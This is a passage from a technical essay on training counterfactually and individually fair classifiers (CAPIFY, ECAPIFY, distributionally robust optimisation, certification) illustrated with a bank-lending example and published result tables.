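3. The straight-line change is at most Δ‖∇ℓ‖\*, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the non-sensitive exogenous variables and ‖·‖\* is the dual norm.
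4. Taking the worst twin separately for each part can only increase the total, so

worst loss in the ball ≤ maxₛ ℓ(v̈_s) + maxₛ (Δ‖∇ℓ(v̈_s)‖\* + γ(Δ, v̈_s)).

For the man, the twin term is 2.127. At his twin, the loss rises by 0.881 for each unit the score falls, and the score changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, so the gradient term is 0.05 × 0.881 × 3 = 0.132. The curvature term is 0.001. The total is 2.260, almost exactly the worst loss a search would have found.

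The curvature term matters more for neural networks because they can learn to make the loss curve sharply, and gradient steps can then miss the person with the highest loss. Penalising the curvature makes the straight-line approximation more reliable. CAPIFY takes this idea from work by Qin and colleagues on image classifiers.

Ehyaei and colleagues train with a penalty that differs from this bound. They add the person's own loss to the twin term, although the person is already one of the candidates for worst twin. They compute the gradient and curvature terms only at the person, to save computation. They also omit the factor Δ from the gradient term and give all three terms a weight of 1 in the experiments. For a radius of 0.05, the gradient therefore counts twenty times as much as in the derivation. A heavy gradient penalty flattens the classifier's output, which could reduce accuracy without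 helping twins.

### What CAPIFY achieved and what it cost

The experiments used 100 random seeds for each of six datasets. Two datasets were real (Adult and COMPAS), one was a partly synthetic loan dataset, and three came from invented equations. The classifiers were logistic regressions for the independent and linear synthetic data, and neural networks for the rest. The table compares ordinary training with CAPIFY on the unfair area at radius 0.05 and the share of people whose twins get a different answer.

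| Data | Accuracy | Unfair area | Twins disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.07 | 0.18 → 0.03 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 → 0.63 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.17 → 0.01 |
| Synthetic, independent features | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.15 |
| Loans | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.35 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.22 |
| Synthetic, non-linear | 0.71 → 0.45 | 0.57 → 0.38 | 0.54 → 0.36 |

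On the two real datasets, CAPIFY removed about two thirds or more of the unfair area, while accuracy fell by two points on Adult and five on COMPAS. Nearly all of the gain came from twins. The share of people who would get a different answer after a small change with their sex held fixed rose from 0.04 to 0.05 on Adult and stayed at 0.04 on COMPAS. So the twin term seems to have produced the gain on these datasets, with no visible benefit from the other two terms.

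CAPIFY's accuracy of 45 per cent on the non-linear data is much worse than a normal trade-off. Reversing every answer would raise accuracy to 55 per cent and leave the unfair area unchanged. Approving everybody would be better still, because it would leave no unfair area and be right at least half the time. By the formula that Ehyaei and colleagues give for these labels, everyone has at least a one-half chance of a positive label. CAPIFY's answers still had a positive correlation with the labels (0.25, against 0.42 for ordinary training). Together with an accuracy below one half, this suggests that the classifier rejected most people when most should have been accepted. Moving its cut-off might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

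On the loan data, ordinary adversarial training, which does not use twins, arguably offered a better trade-off than CAPIFY. It reduced the unfair area from 0.35 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by four points, while CAPIFY reduced the area to 0.22 and lowered accuracy by fifteen points. Ehyaei and colleagues report that CAPIFY does best on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness. If this measure is accuracy minus unfair area, CAPIFY does best on four of the six datasets, but not on the loan or non-linear data.

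The other methods compared were the method of Qin and colleagues without twins, a method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that favours classifiers under which a small change would get a person accepted, and the direct causal search. None had an unfair area as small as CAPIFY's on any dataset. The direct search had an unfair area of 0.23 on Adult, slightly worse than ordinary training.

On the linear synthetic data, ordinary adversarial training and the direct causal search both had an unfair area of 0.90, meaning that nine people in ten got a different answer from their twins. These classifiers must therefore have decided almost entirely by the sensitive attribute. Their accuracy of 0.59 is consistent with this, since the attribute alone predicts the right answer about 60 per cent of the time. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker can alter every feature except the sensitive attribute,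 which makes that attribute the safest one to rely on. The causal attacker can switch the attribute too, so the identical result for the direct causal search suggests that it was not finding the twins.

### Taking the twins from a learned distance

CAPIFY needs the causal equations to compute twins. ECAPIFY, which Ehyaei and colleagues introduced in the *Causal Fair Metric* preprint, is for a bank that has only a distance learned from judged pairs. It estimates each person's twins from that distance and penalises

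maxₛ { μ₁ ℓ(v̈_s) + μ₂ |Δ · ∇ℓ(v̈_s)| + μ₃ γ̂(v̈_s) },

where the μs are weights, Δ is now a particular small change to the features, and γ̂ is the error of the straight-line approximation for that change. Unlike CAPIFY, it evaluates all three terms at the same twin and picks the twin with the largest total. Its small changes are changes to the recorded features, since without the equations nobody can say how an extra 0.05 of u_E would feed through to income.

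Ehyaei and colleagues report that, at radius 0.01, ECAPIFY reduced the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY, did clearly better than ordinary and adversarial training, and kept high accuracy. They show this in bar charts and give no table of values.

The result is encouraging but hard to generalise, because a causal model supplied the labels for the learned distance. That distance was also surprisingly imprecise. Even with exact distances as labels, its average error was larger than the radius of 0.01. ECAPIFY probably works because the learned distance is roughly right for twins, and disagreements between twins made up most of the unfair area on the real data. It would help less where near neighbours are the main problem.

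### Moving a whole population

CAPIFY lets the attacker move each person within the same small radius. Distributionally robust optimisation instead lets the attacker move people anywhere, provided that the average distance moved across the population is at most δ. Training then minimises the average loss on the worst population the attacker can produce. Ehyaei and colleagues measure distance with the causal fair metric, so replacing a man by his twin counts as zero distance. They treat any change to a person's recorded outcome as an infinite distance, which rules it out.

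Nobody can search every possible population, so the method relies on a duality theorem. Let λ be a price per unit of distance. The theorem says that

worst average loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + average over people of max over v′ of [ ℓ(v′) − λ d(v, v′) ] }.

For each person, one finds the destination v′ with the highest loss after paying for the journey. One then chooses the price at which the attacker just uses up the budget. An impossible search over populations becomes a separate search for each person and a single number λ. (If the budget limits the average of the distance raised to a power p, then δ and d carry that power too.)

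Ehyaei and colleagues argue that the standard theorems fail for a causal fair metric, because many of them assume that only identical points are at distance zero. With an ordinary distance, an attacker with a budget of zero can change nothing, so the worst average loss equals the average loss on the data. With a causal fair metric, the same attacker can still swap the man for his twin and raise his loss from 0.13 to 2.13. Any result that describes the worst case as the ordinary loss plus a penalty is therefore wrong for this distance.

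Their repaired theorem splits the search for v′ in two:

worst average loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ + average over people of maxₛ max over t of [ ℓ(v̈_s + t) − λ‖t‖ ] },

where v̈_s + t stands for the twin with the non-sensitive exogenous variables shifted by t. The attacker first picks a twin at no cost and then pays for any further shift. The change to the theory is perhaps smaller than they suggest. The general duality theorem that they quote in their own appendix requires only that the cost from a point to itself be zero, and some continuity, so the formula with v′ would seem to hold for twins as it stands. The important new results are the penalties that follow from splitting the search.

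### The worst case for a linear score

When the causal equations and the score are both linear, the worst case has an exact formula. For p = 1 and the cross-entropy loss, it is

worst average loss = average loss at the worst twin + δ × ‖b‖\*,

where b lists how much the score changes per unit of each non-sensitive exogenous variable. For other losses, the second term is multiplied by the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 here.

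The bank's two main scores, E + I and E + I − 4G, differ only in how they depend on gender, so b = (3, 1) for both. When the distance adds up absolute differences, the dual norm is the largest entry, so the penalty is 3δ, or 0.15 at δ = 0.05, for both the fair score and the unfair one. The twin term distinguishes them, as the man's loss shows.

| Score | Penalty at δ = 0.05 | Worst-twin loss if he repays | Worst-twin loss if he defaults |
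|---|---|---|---|
| E + I | 0.15 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| E + I − 4G | 0.15 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 3E − I | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Whether the man repays or defaults, E + I is badly wrong about either him or his twin. The same comparison between E + I and E + I − 4G holds for everybody. If T stands for 3u_E + u_I, a man scores T + 4 under E + I and his female twin scores T, while both score T under E + I − 4G. For somebody who repays, the worst twin is the one with the lower score, which is T in both cases. For somebody who defaults, it is the one with the higher score, which is T + 4 under E + I and T under E + I − 4G. Lowering every E + I score by 2 would only spread the extra loss over people who repay and people who default.

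The worst case in this formula adds 0.15 to the man's loss, slightly more than the 0.13 that CAPIFY's attacker adds at the same radius, because the attacker here can use the whole budget to move a tiny share of people very far. A bank worried about ordinary measurement error might find CAPIFY's attacker more realistic.

If the sensitive attribute can take arbitrarily large values, the attacker can change it without adding any distance and push people's scores up or down without limit, unless the attribute has no total effect on the score. Training therefore has to produce a counterfactually fair classifier to keep the worst-case loss finite. In the example, gender has only two values, so a gap between twins adds only a finite amount to the loss, and training may leave some gap if that improves predictions.

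For non-linear models, Ehyaei and colleagues derive an approximation whose error shrinks with δ². It is again the average loss at the worst twin plus a gradient penalty, now computed at the twins and multiplied by δ. These are CAPIFY's first two terms, but with the gradient penalty weighted as CAPIFY's own derivation implies.

### Results for the population method

They tested the method with logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and the linear synthetic data, again with 100 seeds.

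| Data | Accuracy | Unfair area at 0.05 | Twins disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.05 → 0.04 | 0.02 → 0.00 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.26 → 0.05 | 0.22 → 0.01 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.38 → 0.03 |

The COMPAS and synthetic results are very good, but the Adult result looks like a poor trade-off, since the bank would lose six points of accuracy to reduce the unfair area by one point. About 76 per cent of people in the original Adult data earn less than the $50,000 threshold. If the split was similar after pre-processing, predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate and perfectly fair. Disagreements between near neighbours of the same sex also rose slightly on Adult, from 0.03 to 0.04. Ehyaei and colleagues say this is probably because linear equations describe those data poorly.

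The linear synthetic data allow a fairer comparison with CAPIFY, because both papers used the same equations and logistic regression. The equations are X₁ = 2S + U₁ and X₂ = S − X₁ + U₂, where S is the sensitive attribute, and the probability of a positive label is the logistic function of X₁ + X₂, which equals S + U₂. The best possible classifier uses this sum and is right about 70 per cent of the time. The best classifier that treats twins alike can use only U₂, through the score X₁ + X₂ − S, and is right about 68 per cent of the time. Complete fairness between twins therefore lowers accuracy by about two points. The population method lowered it by three points and left 3 per cent of people with a twin who got a different answer. CAPIFY lowered it by six points and left 15 per cent, so most of its loss on these data came from the method and its settings.

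The baseline results also differ widely between the papers. Ordinary adversarial training on these equations gave an unfair area of 0.90 in one paper and 0.20 in the other. On Adult, ordinary training gave 0.21 with a neural network and 0.05 with logistic regression, at nearly the same accuracy. If the two papers measured distance on Adult in the same way, switching to logistic regression improved fairness at least as much as CAPIFY did, so a bank should try the simpler model first.

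### Whose outcome does the twin get?

Both methods compare the twin's prediction with the original person's recorded outcome. If the man repaid his loan, training treats a low score for his twin as an error, on the assumption that she would have repaid too. But her income is −2 and his is 1, and repayment may well depend on income. If the causal model were extended to include repayment, one could compute her outcome, which might differ from his. Training on his outcome is reasonable if the bank regards the effect of gender on repayment as unjust and thinks it should not affect her score. This is a policy decision, but it is left implicit in the formulas.

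Another approach penalises the difference between the two predictions without using the outcome in the comparison. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (Wasif, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) does this for organisations that train a classifier together without sharing their records. In the paper's example, a bank holds account histories, an employer incomes, and a credit bureau other indicators of risk. One trusted party holds the sensitive attribute.

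Nobody in this arrangement has a full causal model, so Wasif and colleagues sort features into three groups: non-descendants; permitted mediators, which may change with the sensitive attribute; and impermissible proxies, which should not carry its influence. To find features to review, each organisation predicts each of its features from its others, with and without a deliberately blurred summary of the sensitive attribute, and flags those the summary helps predict. This test detects statistical dependence, so it may flag a feature that the attribute does not cause. Wasif and colleagues therefore leave the final sorting to a declared policy.

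During training, each organisation generates an altered record that changes only the permitted mediators, and the central server penalises any resulting change in the prediction. On three datasets covering credit, healthcare and criminal justice, this method reportedly reduced the rate at which decisions flipped by up to 98 per cent compared with strong rival methods, with equal or better accuracy.

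A flip here differs from both a disagreement between full twins and the path-specific comparison. If the policy permits the effect of gender on education, the man's path-specific twin keeps his education, so a score may use education freely. Under the method of Wasif and colleagues, his altered record has a different education, and the penalty discourages changes in the score based on that difference. They say they aim to keep decisions stable under permitted changes, and do not claim to remove every effect through mediators. Their method also has no counterpart to the distance between people who are not twins.

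### From a penalty to a guarantee

Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that adding a penalty does not guarantee an individually fair classifier. The worst-case loss gives only a weak bound on the unfair area. If two people in the same ball get different answers, one of those answers must contradict the recorded outcome, and a wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The unfair area on the training records is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.69. But that loss also includes ordinary mistakes, so the bound for a classifier that is right 68 per cent of the time can never fall below 32 per cent, even if every pair of twins gets the same answer.

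Certification proves, for a given classifier and person, that nobody within a stated distance gets a different decision. For a linear score, the proof requires only the arithmetic used to find the unfair area. A bank using E + I − 4G can therefore certify the man's rejection for any radius below 2/3, the radius at which he enters that area.

Neural networks need specialised software. Ehyaei and colleagues list several methods built for other distances. Benussi and colleagues certify standard neural networks for the version of individual fairness that has a cut-off. Yeom and Fredrikson use random noise to guarantee fairness under weighted distances between features, and Ruoss and colleagues learn representations of people that come with fairness certificates.

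Methods of this kind could probably accept a causal fair metric with little change when the causal model is linear. With straight-line distance on u_E and u_I, the squared distance between two applicants is

(ΔE − ΔG)² + (ΔI − ΔG − 2ΔE)²,

where ΔG, ΔE and ΔI are the differences in their features. This is a Mahalanobis distance, a type that Ehyaei and colleagues list among the usual choices for fair metrics. The complication is that it is zero in the direction (1, 1, 3), from a woman to her male twin, so a region of nearby points would extend for ever in that direction. The remedy is to run the certifier once for each gender. One puts the causal equations in front of the network as an extra layer, so that it takes u_E and u_I as inputs, fixes gender, and certifies an ordinary ball around the person's values. If the answer is constant for each gender and the same for both, nobody in the causal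 ball gets a different one.

Random noise can make any classifier satisfy the Lipschitz condition. Before each decision, the bank picks a gender with equal probability and adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to u_E and u_I. It then computes the features of this imaginary applicant and applies its classifier. An applicant's chance of approval depends only on u_E and u_I, so twins have the same chance. Whatever the classifier, that chance changes by at most 0.4/σ per unit of straight-line distance, so L is 1 when σ = 0.4. With this much noise, the rule E + I ≥ 0, which otherwise accepts the man and rejects his twin, gives each of them a 50 per cent chance of approval. The rule E + I − 4G ≥ 0 gives each about a 6 per cent chance.

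Because the decisions are partly random, an applicant could get a different answer by applying again, unless the bank stores the random draws. Many people would also object to a bank deciding loans this way, although the Lipschitz condition nearly requires it.

| Method | What the bank needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| CAPIFY | Causal equations | Fewer disagreements, mainly between twins; no guarantee |
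| ECAPIFY | Many judged pairs of people | The same, if the learned distance finds the right twins |
| Population method | Additive-noise equations, linear ones for the exact formula | The lowest worst-case average loss, which is not a limit on the unfair area |
| Penalty on changed predictions (Wasif and colleagues) | A policy that sorts the features, and a trusted holder of the sensitive attribute | Steadier predictions under permitted changes |
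| Certification | Causal equations and a verifier for the classifier | Proof for one person at a time, at a stated radius |
| Random noise | Causal equations and permission to randomise | The Lipschitz condition for everybody |

A bank that trusts linear equations can treat twins alike by fitting its score to u_E and u_I directly, as FairLearning does, so it does not need to train against an attacker. The population method is more useful when the bank wants to trade some fairness between twins for accuracy, because it weighs both in a single formula. With a neural network, the gradient weight from the derivation seems a better starting point than CAPIFY's weight of 1, and comparing the result with a constant classifier would reveal a failure like the one on the non-linear data. A certificate covers only the twins that the causal equations produce. If the income equation for women were actually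 I = 2E − u_I, a certifier using the original equation would still issue a proof for the man, but the proof would cover the wrong woman as his twin.
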